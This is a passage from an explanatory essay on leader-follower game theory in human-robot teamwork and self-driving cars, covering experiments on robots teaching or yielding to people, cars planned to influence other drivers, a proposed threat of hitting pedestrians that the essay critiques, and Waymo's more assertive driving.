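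| | Human: clear cups | Human: clear cups, move bin | Human: clear cups, move bin, empty bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robot: nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Robot: both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At the start, the person sees no reason to do more than clear the cups, so in a single round the robot should stay idle. Over three rounds, it has to weigh early losses against what the person learns from them. The next table gives the expected payoffs if the robot repeats one action throughout and α is 0.9, the value the researchers chose.

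| Robot's action | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Nearest bottle | 1 | 2.8 | 2.98 | 6.78 |
| Both bottles | 0 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 7.56 |

After one failed attempt at both bottles, the person gives the right reply with probability 0.9, for an expected score of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points. Someone who doesn't learn from the first failure gets another chance in the second round, so the probability rises to 0.99 by the third. With three rounds, the robot therefore does best to open with an attempt that it knows will fail, as long as α is above about 0.63. With only two rounds, it would do better to stay idle and collect 4 points.

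Planning is harder in larger tasks. The robot has to track whether each of its actions is untried, is one the person may have learned from, or is one they have certainly learned from. Three actions give 27 combinations and 20 give nearly 3.5 billion. The problem becomes easy if the robot can observe directly whether the person has learned. Nikolaidis and colleagues prove that the robot should then never switch from an action the person has learned from to one they have not. A better action makes up for its early losses over the remaining rounds, so if teaching it is ever worthwhile, teaching it earlier is worth more.

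The rival robot in the experiment assumed complete adaptation, meaning that a person who learns anything from a round learns every row at once. Under that assumption, the robot gives up fewer points by teaching with the nearest bottle, which still puts one object in a bin, and then trying for both. Its expected score is 1 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 8.56 points. If people learn one row at a time, it scores no points in the second round, and its total is 1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6.

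Sixty people from a university campus each played three rounds. In one version, the experimenter asked participants after every round how they would respond if the robot did the same again, and recorded in the robot's program whether they had learned. The robot that assumed partial adaptation earned 42 per cent more than the other robot when these questions were left out and 52 per cent more when they were included. The assumption had a significant effect (F(1,56) = 18.58, p < 0.001), but the questions did not.

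For the version without questions, the calculation above gives a larger gap, of 64 per cent. Some people did better than the model allows. Of ten people who had seen the robot reach only for the nearest bottle, four still emptied the far one in the second round, two of them because there was time to do it. Of the 11 people who had watched the deliberate failure, eight (73 per cent) gave the right reply in the second round, compared with the assumed 90 per cent, but chance could explain the difference. The robot's plan would still be the best at α = 0.73, with 6.63 points against 6.31 for the nearest bottle and 6 for idling. Everyone had learned by the third round.

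Other people might learn more slowly, because the experimenter told these participants that the robot's motors had exceeded their torque limits and explained what torque is, which a household robot may not do. The payoff matrix also leaves out how a failure affects the person's opinion of the robot. If people stop giving work to a robot that has just failed in front of them, the opening failure loses more than one round's points.

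### Yielding to people who refuse

The robot in the table-carrying study from the first section faces a different kind of uncertainty. The person can see which way the robot is turning the table, but the robot does not know whether the person will switch to that direction. Here α is the probability that they will. Nikolaidis and colleagues gave the robot five possible values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and had it update the probability of each as the person acted.

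A simplified calculation shows how refusals lead the robot to yield. If all five values are equally likely at first, the robot expects the person to switch with probability one half. One refusal lowers this to a quarter, and two lower it to a sixth. Suppose the finished job is worth 2 if done the robot's way and 1 if done the person's way, and each blocked step reduces the value of whatever the pair goes on to achieve by 15 per cent. After one refusal, insisting once more is worth 0.85 × (¼ × 2 + ¾ × 1), or about 1.06, compared with 1 for yielding at once, so the robot insists. After two refusals, insisting is worth only about 0.99, so the robot yields.

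The robot needs to remember more than one previous step to judge correctly whether a person is willing to adapt. In a pilot with 30 people, it considered only the previous step, and in 23 per cent of cases the two partners kept changing direction at the same moment. When the person then returned to their original direction, the robot had just been turning the table that way, so it wrongly inferred that the person was willing to adapt. With a memory of three steps, it correctly inferred from the same behaviour that the person was reluctant.

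The main experiment compared this robot with two others, testing each with 23 people. The researchers excluded anyone who preferred the robot's way from the start, so that adapting to the robot would be a real change.

| Robot | How it behaves | People who ended up using the robot's way |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Always insists | All |
| Mutual adaptation | Insists at first, then yields to people who refuse | 57% |
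| Cross-training | Swaps roles with the person to learn their preference | 26% |

The difference between the last two robots is significant (p = 0.036). The fixed robot did best on the task alone, because the table could not reach the door any other way. But people rated the mutually adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one (p = 0.048), and a fifth of those who worked with the fixed robot commented that it was badly designed or programmed. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between these two groups. The mutually adaptive robot's ratings for trust and collaboration were no worse than the cross-training robot's, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale.

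The trust result only just reaches significance, and since people saw the robot only on video, it may not carry over to a robot in the same room. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) found that people beside a real robot based their trust on its physical presence and what they saw it do, while people in a virtual version relied on its alerts and performance. Those with the real robot also kept its autonomy to a minimum, which suggests they might be less willing to follow.

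Nikolaidis and colleagues expected people to trust a robot that yielded, and later to follow it because they trusted it. They had 43 people do the task in two parts, and the robot started the second part with no memory of the first. Trust did rise among the people who had refused to adapt. But only 13 per cent of them switched in the second part, so the share of all participants using the robot's way rose only from 47 to 53 per cent, not a significant change. The researchers attribute this to these people becoming more confident that their own way would work, which was reasonable because the robot gave in during both parts. In leader-follower terms, a stubborn partner learns to lead when the robot yields after a few refusals.

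The people most likely to adapt were those who trusted the robot more beforehand and felt less sure of themselves. Neither trait indicates who would benefit most from adapting. Willingness to adapt also carried over only partly from one task to another. When 58 people first moved the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway, 79 per cent of those who had insisted on their own way with the table insisted again, but only half of those who had adapted did so again. A robot can therefore treat an earlier refusal as a sign that the person may refuse again, but should not assume that people who adapted before will do so in a new task.

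### Sharing control of a movement

When a person and a robot hold the same object, each can supply any share of the force, so neither has to lead or follow completely. Some controllers shift that share continuously. *Human–Robot Role Arbitration via Differential Game Theory* (Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi, 2023) describes a robot arm that recalculates a setting between 0 and 1 as a person moves it. The setting falls when the arm comes near an obstacle, its target or the limit of its reach. Above 0.5, the controller solves a cooperative game that favours the person's intended path. Below 0.5, it switches to a non-cooperative game and pulls towards its own path. Neither is a Stackelberg game, because the controller looks for a joint optimum in the first and a Nash equilibrium in the second. "Leader" here means the partner whose objective has more weight at that moment.

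Five people tried this controller and two standard ones: manual guidance, which lets the arm go wherever the person pushes it, and impedance control, which acts like a spring that pulls the arm back to a planned path.

| Task | Manual guidance | Impedance control | Switching controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle that only the robot knows about | Hits it | Nearly always avoids it | Nearly always avoids it |
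| Obstacle that only the person knows about | Avoids it but overreaches | Avoids it but overreaches slightly | Avoids it and stays closest to safe limits |
| Extra stop that only the person knows about | Reaches it | Misses it | Reaches it |

Each standard controller fails when the wrong partner has the information. With manual guidance, two of the five people stretched the arm so far that it made an emergency stop. The results fit the earlier theoretical argument that the better-informed partner should lead, and they also show that this partner can change several times within one movement. However, the researchers told participants that the robot might take control and asked them to let it lead when they felt it do so. The experiment therefore shows that the handover works with willing people, but not how many would resist the robot without that instruction.

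A similar setting can determine who bears the effort. *Non Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human-Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) calculates paths for a human and a robot that must not get in each other's way. With the setting at 0.05, the human goes straight to the destination and the robot takes a detour. At 0.5, the two share the effort more equally. The human's effort is lowest when the robot only responds. Both players follow the calculated solution in this scenario, so it shows how the designers intend to divide the effort and is not evidence about real behaviour.

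When the robot does take over, the person has to notice, and Franceschi and colleagues point out that they can feel it in the force on the handle. *Follow the force* (Liu, Leib and Franklin, 2023) tested how much such feedback helps. Each of 11 people used a robotic handle to control the left side of a virtual board while one of two programs controlled the right side, and together they tilted the board to roll a ball to a target. One program reacted six times as strongly to the ball as the other. The handle passed on forces from the board in only some blocks of trials.

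People did more than half of the tilting with the passive program and less than half with the active one. Liu and colleagues call whoever does more the leader. In a Stackelberg game, however, both programs would count as leaders, because each kept to a fixed rule and the person adapted to it. The researchers also simulated a player that always aimed to balance errors against effort, and it changed roles between the two programs much as people did. Doing most of the tilting with a passive partner can therefore be a follower's best response.

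With the active program, people who could feel the forces moved in step with it more of the time and lagged less far behind it. Force feedback made no significant difference to coordination with the passive program, or to how long the task took with either program. An agent that takes the active role should therefore let people feel what it is doing, though this may not make the task faster.

*Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), named after a classic list of what people and machines each do better, examined a fixed division of labour. In a blending task, 26 people tried all four ways of dividing control over a tool's position and force between themselves and a robot. The results supported giving each function to the partner better suited to it. Somewhat surprisingly, people gave their second-highest acceptance ratings to the arrangement in which the robot controlled both and they only supervised.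 Giving up control of the position did affect their sense of autonomy, so they may have missed having control while still valuing the robot's help.

### Who wants to lead a robot

If people differ in how much they want to lead, a robot could adjust its role to each person. In *Human Leading or Following Preferences*, Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues (2024) had 48 people arrange coloured blocks with a mobile robot. Participants had 45 seconds to memorise a pattern of 20 colours, then got a sheet that listed two possible colours for some spots. The robot knew the whole pattern but moved more slowly. The person and the robot could each choose blocks to place or assign blocks to the other. From the person's choices and mistakes, the robot estimated how much they wanted to lead and how well they were doing. It accommodated people who wanted to lead but took over more of the planning when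 they made errors.

In interviews afterwards, 17 people clearly preferred to lead and 20 leaned towards leading, even though the robot had the better memory. Seven preferred or leaned towards following, and four fitted none of these groups. When the pattern was hardest, though, participants chose fewer blocks for themselves and left more for the robot to assign. One participant said of the division of labour, "Mentally, it can compensate for me, but physically, I can compensate for it."

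Trust in the robot rose over the session, and people reported less mental effort and frustration than when they had worked alone. These ratings are weak evidence that adjusting roles helped, because no group worked with a robot whose role was fixed. Everyone also worked alone first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Only seven people preferred following, too few to compare reliably with those who preferred leading. People with a more authoritarian leadership style trusted the robot more at the outset and accepted more of its assignments, which gives little support to the idea that people who like to command are bad followers. However, the interface made refusing an assignment deliberately awkward, which may explain some of this acceptance.

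What people say they want can also differ from what they choose. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues describe a household study in which people said they preferred to keep control but tended to favour a robot that fetched biscuits by itself. They also cite a warehouse study in which people picked more orders when they led the robot and made fewer mistakes when they followed it. Following is therefore better for the firm if errors cost it more than delays, but neither figure measures which arrangement the workers prefer.

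*Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that varies the roles. Participants built two tangram figures with a robot. In one condition, they could add pieces whenever they liked, and the system chose the robot's tasks to fit their progress. In the other, a screen assigned tasks to both partners. The researchers timed the assembly, recorded how long each participant's hand stayed still, and asked participants whether the robot's choices were clear and predictable. The first condition is close to the human-led game. In the second, neither partner leads because both follow an assigned plan, so the comparison does not test a robot that leads by acting first.

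A robot that adapts is not always easier to work with. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) compared a trained robot teammate with a fine-tuned version of it. On five-point scales, people reported less trust in the fine-tuned robot (3.20 against 3.54) and a higher workload when working with it (2.99 against 2.38). The researchers suggest that personalising a robot can make it less predictable. A person trying to adapt to a robot that is also adapting to them has to keep readjusting, and a more consistent robot may reduce that work.

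Software agents must also choose when to involve a person. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), four AI models shared a maze with human partners, and the researchers varied whether the human had the advantage on a given task. The models that did better alone were also more selective about involving the human. This is only an association, based on four models, one maze and very few human players, but it suggests that skill at a task and judgement about when to hand over the lead may improve together.

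### After the first few encounters

The table-clearing task lasted three rounds, and the main table-carrying task lasted two trips for people with the fixed or mutually adaptive robot. Both were too short to establish whether following a robot is good for the follower. Suppose learning the robot's way takes 5 points' worth of effort and then earns the person 1 extra point per trip. Compared with never switching, they are 3 points worse off after two trips but 5 points better off after ten. A short study can also make following look better than it is, if the robot's way strains the person's back a little on every trip.

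The measures also reveal little about the follower's own payoff. In the table-clearing game, both partners receive the same payoff by assumption, so the follower cannot lose while the team gains. The table-carrying study recorded who switched and how people rated the robot, but not whether switching made them better off. Trust ratings can't show this, because people who trust a robot more may be better off with it or may just have stopped checking what it does.

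*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods for influencing people work in the first few interactions but lose their effect as people learn to avoid or ignore the robot. These methods assume that a person will always respond to the same action in the same way. However, a driver who slows down the first few times an automated car cuts in may later speed up to keep it out. In Stackelberg terms, the robot has committed to an action based on a best response that the person no longer gives.

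Sagheb and colleagues built a robot that estimates how its current actions will change the person's future responses, and keeps revising that estimate. They tested the approach with 11 people who interacted with a drone and 20 who drove a simulated car beside an automated one. Over more than 25 interactions, the approach maintained the robot's influence better than earlier methods. But the researchers count a change in someone's behaviour as influence only if it increases the robot's reward. A person who learns to ignore the robot therefore counts as a failure of the method, even if ignoring it is better for that person.

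## Observation from road traffic: self-driving cars that yield or insist

A self-driving car changing lanes in heavy traffic needs another driver to make room. The usual planning programs predicted where other cars would go and kept out of their way, so the human drivers led and the car followed, waiting for a gap. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues reversed the roles by having the car's planner assume that other drivers would react to its moves.

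### Planning to influence a driver

Let x stand for the current positions and speeds, c for the steering and acceleration the car plans over the next few moments, and h for what the human driver does in the same period. Each has a reward to maximise, R_C for the car and R_H for the human. The program predicts the human's best response,

h\*(c) = the h that maximises R_H(x, c, h),

and then chooses the c that maximises R_C(x, c, h\*(c)). This is the Stackelberg calculation with the car as leader. The human's reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars. The researchers estimated the weights by inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations in a driving simulator.

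To improve a plan, the program calculates how a small change in c would affect the car's reward, both directly and through the human's response. If the program assumed that a human driver would hold a fixed speed, the risk of a collision would rule out pulling in ahead of them. If it predicts that the driver will brake, the calculated risk is much lower and the car pulls in. The car carries out only the first step of each plan before the program recalculates, which limits how much it commits to at a time, but it cannot easily undo a lane change once it is halfway into the lane.

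In simulation, the car produced manoeuvres that nobody had specifically programmed. It merged in front of a human driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and led by giving way at an intersection, where it backed up slightly to get the human to go first.

Ten licensed drivers then met the car in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In some trials the car's reward covered only ordinary driving, and in others it also included a particular effect on the human. All three effects appeared and were highly significant, though people did not respond exactly as the model predicted. Drivers whom the car slowed down travelled less far, but at the intersection its influence let people go first, so whether the human follower gained depended on what the designers had rewarded.

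A car can also use its influence on a human driver to learn that person's driving style. In the companion paper *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues had the car nudge into the human's lane to test how they would respond. This worked significantly better than just watching, both in simulations and in a user study. Like the ConventionPlay agent, the car leads briefly to learn whether to keep leading, but a failed test on the road may do much more harm than a wasted round.

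### Drivers who do not simply follow

Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that this method treats the human as a pure follower. In it, the human has to see or exactly predict the car's path, which is hardly realistic more than a moment ahead, and then accommodate it without trying to change it. Real drivers do try to change it, and may accelerate to close the gap when they see a car about to squeeze in.

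Their alternative divides the next five seconds into half-second steps. Within each step the car still acts first and the human responds, but the car's later actions depend on where both vehicles are by then. A human who closes the gap therefore changes what the car does next. The human's responses follow the quantal response rule from the first section, which allows for mistakes. The solution to this simplified game guides a more detailed planner that looks only half a second ahead.

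The researchers compared planners on a simulated two-lane highway.

| Planner | Merging from behind | Overtaking in the same lane |
|---|---|---|
| Looks half a second ahead | Passes the human but does not merge | Brakes and stays behind |
| Adds the five-second game | Merges in front | Overtakes |
| Also counts on the human to adapt to each change of plan | Cuts in too early and collides | Equally aggressive in one of two versions |

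The collisions happened because the car relied on the human to make way before the human had a reason to. The same assumption could also make a car too cautious. When a simulated human drove at a steady 24 metres per second, a planner that treated the human as a pure follower braked abruptly and stayed behind because it predicted at every step that the human was about to accelerate.

The car's choice also depended on how far it trusted its model of the human driver. It overtook when the rationality parameter λ was 1 but stayed behind when λ was below 0.3, because an unpredictable driver made overtaking too risky. Fisac and colleagues simulated the human drivers, so their results show what goes wrong when a program misjudges its follower, but not how often real drivers refuse to follow. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey,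 still presents the Stackelberg formulation as a standard approach, but notes that solving one optimisation inside another in real time is hard.

A better model of the human does not make a car more considerate. In the overtaking test, one version of the car first came up close behind the human to press them to change lanes, and went around only if they stayed. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that planners based on game theory are making cars more aggressive. It adds a courtesy term to the car's objective and finds that such a term also helps explain recorded human driving. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) has the car maximise the two drivers' combined reward when each needs to move into the other's lane. Both approaches resemble the earlier remedy of giving weight to the follower's payoff when the agent leads.

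Neither remedy protects the drivers further back unless the objective includes them. A car that brakes to let one person in may delay a whole queue. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), each automated car models its influence on only one human driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed, which keeps the problem manageable. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes work on whole road networks, where some automated cars take a longer route to relieve a congested one. In traffic simulations, average delay was four times lower in the best equilibrium with such cars than in the worst equilibrium where everyone chose selfishly. This is equilibrium selection across a road network, but it needs passengers who accept a longer trip or a company that pays them to.

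### Cars that always yield

Most designers have worried about the opposite problem, that a car might hurt someone by insisting. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyze what happens when cars are reliably cautious. It treats a pedestrian and a driver at a crossing as players in a game of chicken. Today the pedestrian usually yields, even with the right of way, because the pedestrian has far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or looking at a phone.

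Suppose crossing at once is worth 1 to the pedestrian and being hit is worth −10,000. If one driver in 1,000 would fail to stop, stepping out is worth about −9 on average, so the pedestrian waits. If a self-driving car fails to stop only once in 100,000 times, stepping out is worth about 0.9, so the pedestrian goes. Human drivers can insist partly because they are fallible, so a safer car loses that advantage even if nobody decided that it should.

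The pedestrian now leads in actions by stepping out first, but the developer had already moved first in choosing a policy, which was that the car stops for anyone in its way. That rule commits the car to following, like the policy m = h in the game of Chasnov and colleagues.

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary of his argument, Millard-Ball imagines people crossing at will, cyclists taking the lane and automated cars cutting in front of one another because the other can be relied on to brake. In the paper itself, he compares the people around such a car to "unaccompanied five-year-old children" who fill the street (quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*).

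Slowing cars can reduce total waiting time. If a pedestrian saves 20 seconds by stepping out and each person in the stopped traffic loses 8, the total falls when the pedestrian delays one or two people and rises when they delay three or more. However, the pedestrian has no reason to consider how many people they delay. Millard-Ball suggests that cities could respond with fences, fewer crossings and stricter enforcement, which would keep traffic moving but disadvantage pedestrians, or could reserve the busiest streets for pedestrians.

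All this comes from a model. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, Millard-Ball had wanted to step in front of a self-driving car but always noticed the cars too late.

### The trouble with a threat

Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, argue that a car that always yields would make no progress in a busy area if every pedestrian exploited it. They cite a questionnaire, an analysis of video recordings, and Millard-Ball's model as evidence that pedestrians may take advantage of such cars once they understand them. In their own model, a car and a pedestrian approach each other square by square, with one parameter for the value of time and one for the harm of a collision.

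They conclude that a car may need to maintain a credible threat of hitting people in its path, or of imposing some smaller penalty on them. The probability of carrying out the threat can be small. If a pedestrian who steps out gains 1 when the car yields and loses c when it does not, the car can deter a rational pedestrian by refusing to yield with a probability just above 1/(c + 1). If c is 10,000, about one refusal in 10,000 encounters is enough.

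The calculation assumes that everyone knows the policy and best-responds to it. A child running after a ball or someone who hasn't seen the car does neither. Suppose a fleet meets a million pedestrians a day and one per cent of them step out without considering the risk. If the cars refuse to yield one time in 10,000, the fleet would hit about one person every day. Misreading the leader's commitment could kill a pedestrian, whereas in a payoff matrix it only loses the follower a few points.

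The threat not to stop is also hard to believe. Once someone is in the road, a car that can stop has a strong reason to, and its developer would face legal action if it didn't. The leader in the Up-and-Down game had the same problem, because it gained by abandoning its announced action after the follower had responded.

A smaller penalty is less dangerous, but the car must impose it more often. If the pedestrian loses only four times as much from a refusal as they would gain by crossing early, the car has to refuse more than one time in five. Camara and Fox also draw on proxemics, the study of personal space, which suggests that the car could penalize pedestrians with discomfort by rolling closer than they like while it can still stop. Even that would frighten some people who had done nothing wrong.

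### Robotaxis that stopped being polite

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has moved away from extreme caution. Its cars used to wait at stop signs for drivers who had arrived at the same time, and to let other drivers in. By late 2025 the company was trying to make them "confidently assertive", a company director said in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). The director said that this was necessary to expand in busy San Francisco and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. The company did not say that people had been exploiting its cars, though that could have contributed to the change.

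Reports of what changed are mostly anecdotes. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. A regular passenger who had avoided taking Waymos downtown now found them as agile as human drivers. Police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that an engineering professor saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, and that the company considers assertive cars more predictable. These accounts are consistent with a car that yields less readily, but they do not show how often it yields or whether other people now cut in on it less.

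The available crash figures do not settle this either. Waymo reported that its cars have 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers, which suggests that they are much safer overall, but the figure does not compare Waymo's earlier driving with its more assertive driving. WDEF's count of 696 crashes involving Waymo since 2021 does not account for fault or distance driven. Fault may become harder to establish because, as Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* points out, claims handlers will need technical help to tell an acceptable assertive manoeuvre from a breach of the duty of care.

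The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities, where they kept encountering situations they had no set response for. In one such case that November, police had slowed traffic on a California freeway to clear debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, then fell back into line after officers closed the gap. The officers acted as leader by blocking the way, and the car yielded only when it had no alternative.

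California banned Waymo's robotaxis from its freeways that month after a series of incidents. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the company then suspended freeway service nationwide and recalled its cars for a software update, because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where people direct traffic. Neither account attributes the incidents to the assertive driving policy. But the incidents show that one fixed degree of assertiveness is not enough, since a car that may reasonably press a hesitant driver must yield immediately to a police officer.

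### Measuring who moves first

Researchers can measure the order of moves without asking anyone about their intentions. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) examined 11,879 encounters between vehicles in six sets of traffic recordings from highways, intersections, roundabouts and city streets. They noted when each vehicle's speed first departed from what the road alone would explain. They called an encounter concurrent if all the changes came within 0.4 seconds of one another, and sequential if they did not.

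Depending on the recordings and the type of encounter, 34 to 59 per cent of encounters were concurrent and 34 to 55 per cent sequential. In most of the rest, only one vehicle changed speed. At roundabouts, for example, 53 per cent of encounters between vehicles on crossing or converging paths were sequential and 34 per cent concurrent. No single game describes all traffic, so a planner that always treats one driver as the leader will often use the wrong model.

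The order was stable in 80 to 100 per cent of the sequential encounters, and Li and colleagues take this as support for leader-follower models. But they called an order stable even if it reversed once, and the typical encounter lasted only two to three and a half seconds, which left little time for a second reversal.

A driver who moves first does not necessarily lead the other. Li and colleagues report a response in about 41 per cent of the cases they could assess. This does not mean that the other 59 per cent ignored the vehicle that moved first, because the calculation excludes drivers who did not respond and includes those who had already changed speed. About 64 per cent of the responses came within 0.4 seconds, faster than most drivers can react to a surprise, so some of these drivers had probably anticipated the other vehicle, or both were reacting to the same thing, such as a queue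 ahead. The study measured speed but not gestures, lights or payoffs, and did not compare automated cars with human-driven ones.

### One policy, many followers

A whole fleet of self-driving cars can run the same software, so a pedestrian who learns that one car always stops has learned something about all of them. The fleet acquires a reputation much faster than any single driver could. In the laboratory, one person usually faces one program, and a person who stands firm against an adaptive assistant may eventually change its behaviour, as in the calculation for the third experiment of Chasnov and colleagues. On the road, most people encounter the fleet's cars too briefly to bargain with them, and one pedestrian who stands firm against a robotaxi has almost no effect on the next software update.

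Thousands of pedestrians together can change how the cars drive if the company sees its cars getting stuck and revises their software. Who leads in the long run may then depend on whether walking habits or software change faster, as in strategic classification. Waymo updates its software regularly, but nobody has established how quickly people change their habits in response.

Small effects on followers also add up over many encounters. Suppose a more assertive policy saves the people in a car 2 seconds per encounter and makes a pedestrian wait 3 seconds longer. Few pedestrians would notice, but over a million encounters passengers would gain about 560 hours and pedestrians would lose about 830. A company that hears mainly from its passengers could consider the change a success.

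Observing traffic cannot establish what caused such a change in waiting times, because nobody assigns the roles at random. Waymo made its cars more assertive while also expanding its service and improving its software in other ways. The people who step out in front of its cars may be bolder than those who wait, and might have done the same in front of a human driver. A company could learn more by randomly choosing each week how soon its cars move off after a stop, from a range of safe delays, and comparing how often people cut in and how long pedestrians wait. However, the pedestrians would be part of an experiment they had not agreed to.
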